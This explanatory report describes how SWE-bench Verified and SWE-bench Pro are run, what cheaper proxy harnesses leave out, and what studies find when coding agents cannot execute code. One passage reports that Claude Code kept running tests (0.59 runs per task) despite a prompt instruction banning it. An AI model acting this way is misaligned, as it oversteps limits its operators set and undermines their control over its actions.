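# Evaluating coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro with simplified harnesses

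## What does a full SWE-bench run consist of?

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are benchmarks for coding agents, meaning fixed sets of programming tasks with a fixed scoring rule (SWE stands for software engineering). Each task comes from the history of a real software project. The agent receives a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the project's code from before it was addressed, and has to fix the bug or add the feature. It succeeds if its code passes tests that it never sees. AI developers publish these scores when they release models, and the scores also inform safety decisions. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), tracking coding abilities is part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities.

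In a *full run* of either benchmark, the agent attempts every task in the set, working inside a prepared copy of each project, and the benchmark's hidden tests grade the result. Running the benchmarks this way, as their makers intended, takes a lot of infrastructure, and developers often use a *proxy harness* instead. A proxy harness is any procedure that needs fewer resources and whose score is used in place of a full run's. Understanding what a proxy leaves out requires knowing what a full run includes.

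### The parts of a task

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, a folder stored with its whole history. Each recorded state of the folder is a commit. A patch, or diff, is a text file that lists which lines to remove and which to add to get from one state to another. An issue is a report from a user or developer about something broken or missing. Someone with a fix sends the project's maintainers a proposed patch, called a pull request, and the maintainers merge it if they approve.

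A unit test is a short piece of code that calls part of a program and checks the result against the expected one. Contributors usually add new tests along with a fix, and SWE-bench uses the tests from a merged fix to check other fixes for the same issue. These are called *fail-to-pass* tests because they fail on the old code and pass on the new. The *pass-to-pass* tests passed before the fix and must still pass after it. The human-written fix, without its tests, is the *gold patch*.

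Old code seldom runs on a new machine unless someone installs the right versions of the language and every library the code uses. A container solves this problem by starting from a saved image that includes the code and everything it needs, and it can run on any suitable computer. In a SWE-bench *task environment*, the image holds the repository at the right commit, its dependencies and a working test runner.

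An agent is a language model together with a program that lets it act. This program, the *scaffold*, passes the model a prompt, carries out its actions, returns the results and enforces limits on time or number of steps. The SWE-bench maintainers supply a simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits. Scaffolds such as SWE-agent, OpenHands and Codex CLI provide more than a command line. A score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the results page of an independent testing firm, gives this as a reason why laboratories report their figures under different methods.

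### One task from start to finish

Django is a widely used Python framework for building websites. The task django__django-11099 takes its name from the project and the number of the pull request that fixed the problem. The original complaint is a ticket on Django's bug tracker by Robert Grosse. Django checks each new username against a regular expression, a compact pattern for text:

`^[\w.@+-]+$`

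The first symbol matches the start of the text, the square brackets enclose the permitted characters, and the dollar sign matches the end. But as Grosse pointed out in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, the dollar sign in Python also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so Django would accept "alice" followed by an invisible newline as a valid name. Grosse suggested replacing the first symbol with `\A` and the dollar sign with `\Z`. The ticket is about 110 words long, names the file, and nearly gives the complete fix.

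The agent starts from this text and from Django at the base commit, the state of the code before the fix. One attempt, from reading the issue to submitting a patch, is a *rollout*. Rollouts vary, but a typical one on so small a task would go roughly like this. The model searches the repository for the validator's name and finds two classes, one for plain ASCII names and one for Unicode names. It writes a throwaway script that passes "alice" plus a newline to both, and sees that neither complains. It edits one line in each class and runs the script again, this time getting the error it was hoping for. It runs Django's existing tests for user accounts in case the edit broke something, and submits. The scaffold compares the edited files with the base commit and saves the difference:

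```diff
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

The gold patch makes exactly this change, once in each class. It keeps the `^` that Grosse wanted to replace, because a Django contributor confirmed that `^` and `\A` behave identically with the settings Django uses. An agent that followed the ticket literally would submit a different patch and still pass, because grading depends only on what the code does.

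The next step is *grading*. The harness, the program that runs the tests, applies the agent's diff to a clean copy of the base commit, puts the hidden tests in place and runs them. A fail-to-pass test for this task has to check that a validator rejects a name with a trailing newline, which the old code would accept. Pass-to-pass tests would cover what already worked, e.g. that the Unicode validator accepts a name with an accent. If the agent had fixed only the ASCII validator, a test of the Unicode validator would still fail, and the agent would get no credit for the half it fixed.

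### The resolve rule

Both benchmarks apply this all-or-nothing standard. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the official page of the newer set, splits it into two conditions: the patch must fix the issue, and it must break nothing that worked. Written out, let Fᵢ be the fail-to-pass tests of task i and Pᵢ its pass-to-pass tests. After the harness has applied the agent's patch,

rᵢ = 1 if every test in Fᵢ and every test in Pᵢ passes, and rᵢ = 0 otherwise.

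The *resolve rate* over N tasks is the mean of these verdicts, as a percentage:

R = 100 × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

When each task gets a single rollout, as is usual, researchers also call this figure pass@1. Each task counts for 0.2 percentage points on Verified, which has 500 tasks, and about 0.14 on the 731 public tasks of Pro. Every listed test must pass, so a correct patch is marked as failed if even one test fails for a reason unrelated to the issue. The result is therefore only as reliable as the test list and the machine that runs it, which is why the makers of both sets put so much effort into screening tests and, for Pro, building the containers by hand.

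### Two uses for the container

A full run uses the task environment for two independent purposes. During the rollout, the agent needs it to execute code when reproducing the bug, trying out an edit, or running the existing tests. During grading, the harness needs it to run the hidden tests.

SWE-bench's own software covers only grading. Its main script takes a file of finished patches, however they were produced. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, the harness builds its containers in three layers: a base image with the language and its tools, an environment image with one repository's dependencies, and an instance image for the single task. It then applies each patch, runs the repository's tests, checks whether the patch resolves the issue and writes a report. Users can test their installation by grading the gold patches, which are the human-written fixes, instead of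 a model's. If a gold patch fails, the set-up is probably at fault.

Proxies remove one or both of these uses. In an *environment-free rollout*, the agent works in a plain Linux image that holds the repository but not its dependencies or test runner. It can read and edit Django but cannot run the script with "alice" in it. The hidden tests may still grade its patch. Another kind of proxy keeps the agent's working environment but replaces the tests with a *verifier*, a model that judges patches without running the tests. If a developer uses both proxies, the project's code never runs. An agent could probably still solve django__django-11099 this way, but that task is unusually easy because the ticket reveals so much of the fix.

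### How Verified came about

The original SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023, has 2,294 issues from 12 open-source Python repositories. Many turned out to be unsuitable for evaluation. Some tests checked for details that the issue never mentioned, some descriptions were ambiguous but the tests accepted only one reading, and some tests passed or failed depending on the operating system or Python version. In 2024, OpenAI had experienced software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers independently reviewing each one. They judged whether the description was clear, the tests were fair and the task was solvable, using what Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, describes as a detailed rubric. They kept 500 problems and discarded the other 71%.

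Most of the remaining tasks are short. Vals AI sorts the 500 tasks by how long they should take to complete: 194 need less than 15 minutes, 261 need between 15 minutes and an hour, and only three need more than four hours. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) report in *SWE-Bench Pro* that the fix changes only one or two lines in 161 of the 500 tasks. The username task is typical of this group, which makes up about a third of the benchmark.

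### How Pro differs

Deng, Da and their co-authors at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, built Pro to be harder and less familiar to the models. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in three parts:

| Part of Pro | Tasks | Repositories | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source | Anyone can download and run the tasks |
| Held out | 858 | 12 open-source | Scale keeps the tasks private, to check later for overfitting to the public part |
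| Commercial | 276 | 18 from startups | Scale publishes scores but not the code |

Outsiders can run only the public part, so nearly every published Pro score refers to those 731 tasks. They cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which tracks the benchmark on its dashboard. Deng and colleagues report that each repository supplies between 50 and 100 tasks, to keep a model from gaining an advantage by knowing one project well. That range fits the open-source parts, but the commercial part averages about 15 tasks per repository.

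The open-source repositories all carry copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source on the same terms. The designers expect AI companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons. The licences can only deter this, since a crawler can fetch public GPL code as easily as any other public code.

SWE-bench Pro also builds its tasks differently, from pairs of consecutive commits in which the later one fixes a bug or adds a feature. Changes to test files between the two commits became the hidden tests, and the other changes became the gold patch. SWE-bench Pro excludes trivial edits, and its average gold patch changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Engineers built each container by hand, ran the tests against the gold patch several times, and dropped any task with inconsistent results. Reviewers then removed tests that were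 too broad or unrelated to the task description.

Commit messages make bad instructions, so people rewrote them for SWE-bench Pro. Each Pro task starts with a problem statement in the style of an issue, followed by a list of *requirements* that spells out the behaviour the hidden tests check. If the tests call new functions or classes by name, the task also has an *interface* section with those names, because a sound solution that used different names would otherwise fail.

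All this makes Pro's prompts long. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), a rival benchmark, presents one Pro task as an example of over-specification. The task asks for the book catalogue Open Library to draw on Google Books, and its description runs to 6,008 characters and mentions about 39 code symbols. Snorkel has an interest in setting its benchmark apart from Pro, but the criticism is hard to dispute. Deng and colleagues themselves say that, with the full text in the prompt, they measure how well a model implements a change from detailed instructions rather than how well it resolves ambiguity. Besides the difference in difficulty, an agent on Verified often has to work out what a terse reporter meant, while an agent on Pro has a specification and much more code to write.

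### Where scores stand

Scores on Verified are close to the maximum. The best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and by September 1 Vals AI reported 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, which leaves 15 of the 500 tasks unresolved. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models. Its table omits newer systems such as Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), dated September 22, describes as a major step up from Opus 5.

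OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public part of Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has now withdrawn its support for both benchmarks. The 80.3% figure comes from Anthropic. R&D World (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, lists it as the score of Claude Mythos 5, with Claude Fable 5 at 80.0%, while The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* attributes the 80.3% to Fable 5. The two scores differ by about two tasks, and the two models share a base model.

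| Model | Verified | Who ran it | Pro, public part | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | Vals AI | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | Vals AI | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | Vals AI | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | Anthropic | 80.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | Anthropic | 80.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | Anthropic | 69.2% | Anthropic |
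| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | Vals AI | 58.6% | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 82.0% | Vals AI | 61.5% | Scale Labs |

Vals AI obtained the same Verified scores as Anthropic for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, to the decimal. The top Pro scores have no such cross-check. Scale Labs' Pro leaderboard has no entry for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Muse Spark 1.1 led it in October 2026, at 61.5% ± 3.1 points.

Pro's climb starts from 23.3%, GPT-5's score in Scale's runs at launch. In Scale's later table, GPT-5 scores 41.8% on the same public tasks at high reasoning effort. Scale has run some models with a spending cap and at most 50 turns, and others with no cap and up to 250 turns, so both the effort setting and the limits may have contributed to the difference. A good part of the 57-point rise seems to come from how evaluators ran the models, since the rise is 38.5 points when counted from GPT-5's later score.

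## What is a proxy harness, and why do labs use one?

A proxy harness drops or replaces at least one part of a full run: the agent's freedom to choose its own steps, the container where it can run code, the hidden tests, or some or all of the tasks. The table sorts proxies by the part they drop or replace. Its last column shows which way the same model's score is likely to move.

| Kind of proxy | What it keeps | Likely effect on the score |
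|---|---|---|
| No runnable code for the agent | The agent, its tools for reading and editing, and usually the hidden tests | Down |
| A fixed pipeline in place of the agent | The model, the tasks and the hidden tests | Up for some older models, probably down for newer ones |
| A model in place of the tests | The rollout and the finished patch | Up for weak agents, down for strong ones |
| Fewer tasks or runs | Everything about the tasks that remain | No fixed direction, but a larger error |
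| A different test altogether | Only the model | No common scale |

An agent that cannot run the code loses its best way of catching its own mistakes. To compensate, *SWE-World* (Sun, Song et al., 2026) uses a language model to predict what the program would have printed. This model is given the gold patch, which the agent does not see, so the predicted output could leak hints about the fix and raise the score.

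In a fixed pipeline, the developer chooses the steps instead of the model. In Agentless, a well-known example, the model locates the faulty code and then writes a repair, and the pipeline checks the result. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists GPT-4o at 38.8% on Verified with Agentless and at 23.2% with SWE-agent. The comparison is less clear for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 50.8% with Agentless and between 33.6% and 53.6% with five other systems. Both models date from 2024. Developers now train models specifically to act as agents, so a fixed pipeline probably limits a current model, although the survey doesn't include this comparison for recent models.

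A verifier can accept a wrong patch or reject a right one, and which error affects the score more depends on how many tasks the agent truly resolves. Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong patches and rejects 10% of right ones. A model that truly resolves 35% of tasks would score 38%, because it produces many wrong patches that the verifier could accept. A model that truly resolves 95% would score 86%. The gap would shrink from 60 points to 48.

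Running only 50 of Verified's 500 tasks leaves each task unchanged. Choosing them at random doesn't bias the score up or down, but each task counts for 2 percentage points instead of 0.2. Choosing tasks that run quickly will probably raise the score, since quick tasks tend to be easy.

A different test can be compared with a full run only by how it ranks models. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models' results on ordinary coding tests before their final training with their scores on Verified afterwards. Rank correlation is 1 when two tests rank the models identically and −1 when the rankings are reversed. The correlation with Verified was 0.83 for RepoBench, where the model completes a line of code using other files in the project, but −0.39 for HumanEval, where it writes short functions.

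### Storage, machines and model use

CAIS's full runs of Pro used 731 containers, built from images that took up 2.3 TB, or about 3 GB per task. Each task had 8 processors and 16 GB of memory, as much as SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* recommends for an entire Windows computer. (Docker is the program that most evaluators use to build and run containers.) Running 32 tasks at once at that rate takes 256 processors and 512 GB of memory. CAIS allowed up to 100 minutes for the agent and another 100 for the tests, and it deleted images after every batch to free disk space.

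The evaluator also has to pay for the model. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026), which predicts agent scores from cheaper tests, estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $1.19 per Verified task, or about $595 for all 500. Its figures for this model total about $1,270 for four agent benchmarks combined, less than the thousands of dollars it says one evaluation can cost. Running each Verified task three times would cost about $1,785. HumanEval, by comparison, costs 0.4 cents a question, or 66 cents for the whole test.

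These expenses are separate, and no single proxy removes them all. An agent in a plain Linux image still reads files and writes code over many turns, so most of the $595 remains. Running fewer tasks cuts the bill in proportion, and switching to a different test can cut it to almost nothing. Environment-free rollouts and verifiers instead reduce the use of containers, so their value depends on how much trouble containers cause.

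### How slow is a full run?

Much of the storage turned out to be avoidable. Images built in layers, as SWE-bench's are, can share one copy of any layer they have in common. Epoch AI found that SWE-bench's original images kept large, identical files in the top layer, which is separate for every task. In one Django image, this layer contained the project's entire history. Moving the history to a shared layer reduced the top one from 330 MB to 40 MB. In an image for matplotlib, a plotting library, the top layer included a set of typesetting programs, and a similar move reduced it from 1,900 MB to 110 MB. A few more changes of this sort gave the following totals:

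| Set of images | Original size | Slimmed size |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 189 GiB | 30 GiB |
| Original SWE-bench (2,290) | 684 GiB | 67 GiB |

(A GiB is about 1.07 GB.) Other published sizes for the original set are much larger. Its makers gave about 2,000 GB, and adding up the image sizes gives 3,129 GiB because that sum counts each shared layer once for every image that uses it. A storage figure quoted as a reason for using a proxy may therefore be several times too high.

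With the slimmed images, Epoch AI ran all of Verified in 62 to 73 minutes on one rented machine with 32 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. The OpenHands team had originally needed several days for 300 tasks, and several hours after spreading the work over 32 machines. Epoch AI cautions that OpenHands probably used less powerful machines. Its own speed also depended on generous access to the models, at roughly 2 million tokens a minute. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.)

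An hour is the best case for today's agents. Epoch AI measured that time with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and stopped each conversation at 300,000 total tokens, counting earlier text again each time the model processed it again. An agent that works longer on each task will need more time, no matter how small the images are.

Epoch AI also published the images, which saves evaluators from building them and makes full runs of Verified more consistent. Building from source is slow, and its results vary over time because the instructions often download the current version of a library. Four of the 2,294 images would no longer build at all.

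Saving time is an even weaker reason to replace the tests. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) timed 7,680 rollouts while training a coding model. The agent's work took 2,308 seconds on average, or about 38 minutes. Grading added between 41 and 180 seconds, depending on whether they ran the tests, used an existing verifier or used their own, also called Dockerless, which explores the repository without running it. Dockerless took 7.2% of the total time, which puts it at the top of that range. Replacing the tests with Dockerless therefore did not make training faster, and even an instant verifier could have saved only a few per cent. These were training tasks, and some projects have much slower tests, but the agent's work would usually still take most of the time.

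Starting the containers takes time too. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (*SWE-MiniSandbox*, 2026) found that preparing a Docker environment took about 89 seconds when 128 were running in parallel, and that grading a patch took about 15 seconds. They stopped their agents after 300 seconds, so preparation made up about a quarter of each rollout. In a 38-minute rollout, the same 89 seconds would be less than 4%.

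A verifier saves the work of preparing a new repository for testing. That work involves finding library versions that work together, identifying the relevant tests, and writing scripts to run them and read the results. Verified and Pro already come with this setup, so a verifier saves much more work for a lab that wants to train on thousands of other projects.

### Machines that cannot run Docker

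Some researchers have enough computing power but no permission to use Docker. Docker needs administrator rights and a permanent background process, which is a security risk on a shared machine. Mount Sinai's *Apptainer/Singularity*, the documentation for the hospital system's computing cluster, gives these reasons for not offering Docker. Users there can instead run Apptainer, a container program that needs no special rights and can convert Docker images. OpenHands' *Apptainer Sandbox* recommends Apptainer for university clusters and for organisations whose security rules restrict Docker.

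If Apptainer runs the official images during both the rollout and grading, the run differs from a full run only in the software that starts the containers. Grading has been harder to set up. In June, Neubig (2026) proposed adding Apptainer grading to OpenHands' benchmark software in *Add Apptainer SWE-bench evaluation*, because researchers on such clusters had been using an improvised script. An automated review of the first version found a serious bug. When a patch could not be applied, the program printed the name of a placeholder instead of the failure message that the grader looks for. According to the review, this would have hidden failures and inflated the pass rate. Neubig fixed the bug, but anyone who writes their own grading script could make a similar mistake without noticing.

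SWE-MiniSandbox runs tasks without containers. It gives each task a private folder, uses Linux features to hide the rest of the disk, and unpacks a small Python environment containing the project's dependencies. The agent can still run code, and the hidden tests can still grade the patch. Preparation takes about 24 seconds instead of 89. Yuan and colleagues report that Verified needs 89 GB with this method, versus 605 GB with the usual images. But Epoch AI measured the original images at 189 GiB, so the 605 GB figure probably includes shared layers more than once. The slimmed images appear to need less space than SWE-MiniSandbox. The main advantage of SWE-MiniSandbox is that it works where Docker is unavailable.

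Yuan and colleagues also checked SWE-MiniSandbox's grading by running finished patches from two models through both it and the official containers. SWE-MiniSandbox passed every patch that the official containers passed, plus 7 more from the smaller model and 11 more from the larger one, which raised their scores by 1.4 and 2.2 points. The researchers could not get some tasks to work properly, so they removed the affected tests from 6 of them and counted the test failures in another 9 as passes. Errors could therefore only raise scores. They estimate that these tasks could change a score by at most 3 points. This error is small and well understood, but it is larger than the gap between some neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

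Restricted internet access also makes Verified harder to run. The SWE-MiniSandbox guide describes how the project's developers ran it on machines that can reach only approved web addresses. They had to change the installation commands, download some source code in advance, and run a local stand-in for a public website that some tests contact. They warn that tasks that work on their system may still fail on someone else's.

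### Code that will not build and models that cannot act

Zeng and colleagues give another reason for avoiding containers: many private and older codebases have no working set-up, or too few tests to grade anything. This is a strong reason to train without containers, but it does not apply to Verified or the public part of Pro, which already have containers and tests. It may still matter for interpreting a score, because if a company plans to use an agent on code that it cannot run, an environment-free rollout matches the job more closely than a full run does.

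Sometimes the model is not ready for a full run. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions and use tools. Yu and colleagues report that base models score near zero on agent benchmarks even with many attempts, because they cannot reliably write a valid command. A full run therefore shows almost nothing about which base model would make the best agent after further training.

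Labs need to know this early because that training is expensive. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) turns successful agent runs and other software tasks into 3,727 questions that a base model can answer. In some, the model sees an issue and the steps taken so far, and must give the best next step. In others, it must pick the real fix from a list that includes failed ones. Yu and colleagues also start from successful runs, but replay each one to find the step at which the tests first pass. They then measure, for example, the probability that the base model assigns to that step.

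Even once a model can act, a lab may want to compare many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA tested an extra stage of training on software data. The researchers compared five versions of the smaller of two models on Verified and Pro, with three attempts at every task, which makes 18,465 rollouts. If each took as long as those in the Dockerless study, the agents would have worked for nearly 12,000 hours in total. Many can work in parallel, but a lab still might not want to do this for every checkpoint.

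### What developers disclose

Labs publish little about how they test models internally. They announce final scores but mostly leave out which cheaper tests they used to choose between earlier versions. A few technical reports from 2025 and 2026 give more detail, but they cannot show how common each kind of proxy is.

NVIDIA shortened the training but kept the evaluation. Singhal and colleagues gave each version the same fine-tuning, which is further training on example agent runs, and then evaluated it with OpenHands. The full fine-tuning used 100 billion tokens, and a quick check used 33 billion. They had also tested base models directly, for example by having them rebuild a file from its edit history, but these scores did not track the later results closely enough to guide their decisions.

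Singhal and colleagues found the quick check useful, but it did not always agree with the longer version. On the larger model, the extra training stage raised the Pro score by 0.1 points after short fine-tuning and lowered it by 2.1 after full fine-tuning. Scores for this model vary by about a point from run to run, and the researchers do not treat the drop as a consistent effect.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding tool company Cursor, describes using lightweight tests to pick a base model and more realistic ones later to evaluate checkpoints. When picking the base model, Cursor considered running speed and tested coding knowledge, the ability to track a program's state, and how well the model predicted the company's own code. It later ran checkpoints in a copy of its product so that they behaved as they would for users. Cursor's computing platform can start more than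 500 isolated environments per second in each cluster, a capacity most academic groups lack, so the company would gain little from an agent that cannot run code.

Others disclose a simpler harness alongside the score. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports 60.4% on Verified, using a pipeline in the style of Agentless. This is a fair score for that system, and is a proxy only if someone treats it as the model's score as a free-acting agent. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduces a newer benchmark in the same format and removes part of Agentless. The original pipeline generates several patches and uses the project's existing tests to help choose between them. Supporting this on the new benchmark would have taken substantial extra engineering, so the researchers generated only one patch per task. That probably lowered Agentless's score relative to the agents it was compared with.

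Zeng and colleagues report both settings for their own models, so readers can see how far the scores differ for the same model. The main results come from full runs, and a separate table gives the environment-free scores. According to the audit *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), even the original SWE-bench paper did not report what it cost to run the models or identify the exact environment images.

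## How much is lost when the agent cannot run the code?

Sun and colleagues point out that many of a coding agent's actions only list, search, read or edit files. The agent can still take these actions in an environment-free rollout, so the loss depends on how much it gains from running the project's code.

### What agents use execution for

Agents run code mainly to reproduce a bug before editing and to check the fix afterwards. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counted test runs in 7,745 published rollouts by twelve models in four scaffolds. The average was 8.8 per task, but GPT-5.2 averaged 2.0 in mini-SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 18.7 in OpenHands.

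Reproducing a bug can reveal where it is, because error messages usually include a file name and line number. Lin and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent solved both with and without execution. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran code before its first edit on 55% of them, and OpenAI's Codex CLI did so on 6%. About half of Claude Code's early runs produced output that could help locate the bug. Claude Code edited at least one of the right files in 97% of these tasks when it could run code and in 98% when it could not. High rates are expected here, since an agent seldom solves a task without finding the right file. The tasks that Claude Code failed both with and without execution are more informative, and the rates there were also close, at 86% and 85%.

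Checking a fix depends on choosing the right test. When Claude Code could run code, it changed its patch after a test run on about two thirds of tasks, so it did respond to the results. But it failed some tasks whether or not it could run code. Of those where it had tried to check its fix, at least one of its own test runs had passed on 81%, compared with 100% for Codex CLI. An agent that misreads the issue will probably write a test based on the same misreading, and passing that test only makes it more confident in the wrong fix.

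### Large models in a plain Linux image

Dockerless reports the broadest comparison in an appendix. Zeng and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 in OpenHands, both in the official containers and in a minimal Ubuntu image that held only the repository. They tested on Verified, Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in several programming languages. Resolve rates were 7.1 points lower on average in the minimal image, and 13.9 points lower at most. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four, lost 3.0 to 4.0 points on each benchmark.

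GPT-5.4's small losses pull the average down, and the other three models must have lost about 8.3 points on average. Because losses differ between models, one that beat GPT-5.4 by 4 points in a full run could easily finish behind it in an environment-free one. A uniform loss would not change the ranking, and a developer could correct for it by adding the same number of points to every score.

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, found larger losses, and an example of this kind of reversal. They also used OpenHands, and averaged three runs for each score:

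| Model | Verified, with execution | Verified, without | Multilingual, with execution | Multilingual, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.2% | 69.5% | 74.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 71.3% | 56.9% | 64.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 69.6% | 59.4% | 54.7% | 44.3% |
| SWE-Hero-32B | 62.2% | 57.7% | 44.1% | 42.2% |

Without execution, Qwen3-Coder-Next drops from second place to last on Verified. It leads SWE-Hero-32B, the researchers' own model, by 9.1 points with execution and trails it by 0.8 without. The order doesn't change on Multilingual, but the gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 30 points to 15.

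The two studies' results may differ partly because one restricted the agent more strictly. Zeng and colleagues let the agent type any command but left out the project's dependencies. Ludwig and colleagues also told the agent that it could not run Python for any purpose, and prohibited the usual commands for running tests and installing software. Those rules prevent even small experiments that don't need the project. With a bare Python interpreter, an agent could try Django's regular expression on "alice" plus a newline without installing Django, and for the username task this would be nearly as good as running Django itself. However, the two studies have no model in common, so the stricter rules may not be the reason for the larger losses.

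### A smaller loss in a controlled test

Lin and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that execution has little effect on whether the agents they tested succeed. They kept each agent and model fixed and varied only how much code it could run, on the first 100 tasks of Verified and the first 100 of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection from the original benchmark. On the Verified tasks, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 67% with unlimited execution and 64% when told not to run tests or project scripts. For Codex CLI with GPT-5.2, the figures were 75% and 73%. None of the differences were statistically significant.

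The ban didn't fully stop Claude Code from running code, though, because it relied on a prompt instruction and missing dependencies. The agent still completed 0.59 test runs per Verified task. When Lin and colleagues blocked the commands for running code, Claude Code scored 63%, 4 points below its unrestricted score. On the 84 tasks where it had fully obeyed the original instruction, the gap was 4.8 points.

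A hundred tasks are also too few to tell a small loss from a moderate one. In the original comparison, Claude Code solved nine Verified tasks only with execution and six only without it. Based on a rough calculation from those 15 tasks, the true effect could be anywhere from a slight gain to a loss of about 10 points. The result for Codex CLI is more precise, and its 90% interval runs from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 4.8. This is consistent with GPT-5.4's loss of 3 to 4 points in the Dockerless study, but it is much weaker evidence about the models that lost 10 or more.

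The difference may arise because some models rely less on execution to begin with. In the published rollouts, GPT-5 ran tests 4.1 times per task in OpenHands, while a Qwen3 model with 480 billion parameters ran them 18.7 times in the same scaffold. What seems to be the same Qwen model lost 10.2 points on Verified in Ludwig and colleagues' table. Two developers' models are not enough to establish a pattern, but counting test runs in ordinary rollouts would be an easy way to guess which models' scores will drop most in an environment-free proxy.

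Running code can also hurt an agent's performance. Lin and colleagues tested an older open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, in an agent called OpenCode. It scored 14% on Verified with unlimited execution, 13% with none, and 17% when told to use only one test run. With unlimited execution, it submitted patches for only 56 of the 100 tasks, compared with 76 when limited to one run, because long test outputs filled its context window. This may also explain why two weak models in the Dockerless results, SWE-Gym-7B and SWE-Dev-7B, scored nearly 3 points higher on Multilingual without the environment than with it.

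On Verified, Lin and colleagues found no sign that execution matters more for bigger fixes, which are more common in Pro. Among the 13 tasks where the gold patch changes four or more separate places, Claude Code resolved six without execution and three with it, though a difference of three tasks means little. Zeng and colleagues found that removing execution lowered the score of their base model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 59.6% to 50.2% on Verified and from 32.3% to 26.0% on Pro. The loss on Pro is smaller in points but larger as a share of the original score, at 20% compared with 16%.

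Banning code execution also cut model costs for some agents. On the Verified tasks, Claude Code used 62% fewer tokens and finished in less than half the time, while Codex CLI used only about 1% fewer tokens and took just as long. Ludwig and colleagues report a 40% saving in the rollouts they collected for training. The saving depends on how much the agent would otherwise have spent on testing.

### Why training with execution makes the loss larger

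The small models in the Dockerless study show how training affects the drop in score without an environment. Three of them started as Qwen3.5-9B. Env-SFT-9B was trained further on 4,000 rollouts from full task environments. Dockerless-SFT-9B was trained the same amount on environment-free rollouts selected by the Dockerless verifier. Dockerless-RL-9B then added reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for good results, again without environments. Another group trained SWE-Lego-8B with environments. Each cell below gives the score with the environment, then without it.

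| Model | Verified | Multilingual | Pro | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.6 → 50.2 | 41.3 → 38.3 | 32.3 → 26.0 | 6.2 |
| Env-SFT-9B | 60.0 → 50.0 | 48.3 → 36.7 | 33.9 → 27.2 | 9.4 |
| Dockerless-SFT-9B | 60.6 → 52.0 | 47.7 → 41.0 | 35.3 → 29.4 | 7.1 |
| Dockerless-RL-9B | 62.0 → 53.8 | 50.0 → 42.3 | 35.2 → 30.6 | 6.8 |
| SWE-Lego-8B | 41.2 → 32.0 | 19.0 → 17.7 | 16.1 → 12.7 | 4.6 |

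Zeng and colleagues write that the ranking is preserved without environments, and Dockerless-RL-9B does come first on all three benchmarks in that setting. With environments, it leads the same group on Verified and Multilingual and trails Dockerless-SFT-9B by only 0.1 points on Pro. But the environment-free results omit a model that beat Dockerless-RL-9B on all three benchmarks when environments were available. That model had the same starting point but was trained in real environments, with test results as its reward, and scored 62.4% on Verified, 51.3% on Multilingual and 35.7% on Pro. It would have been the best test of whether the ranking holds, because its scores could have fallen the most without environments.

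Further down the ranking, the order on Multilingual changes when environments are removed. Env-SFT-9B scores 48.3 with environments and 36.7 without, while Dockerless-SFT-9B scores 47.7 and 41.0. Env-SFT-9B's lead in the full runs is only about two tasks out of 300, too small to separate the two models. The comparison with Qwen3.5-9B is more worrying. Training with environments raised the Multilingual score by 7.0 points in full runs but appears to have lowered it by 1.6 in environment-free runs, so a lab that relied on the environment-free runs would have discarded a training method that worked.

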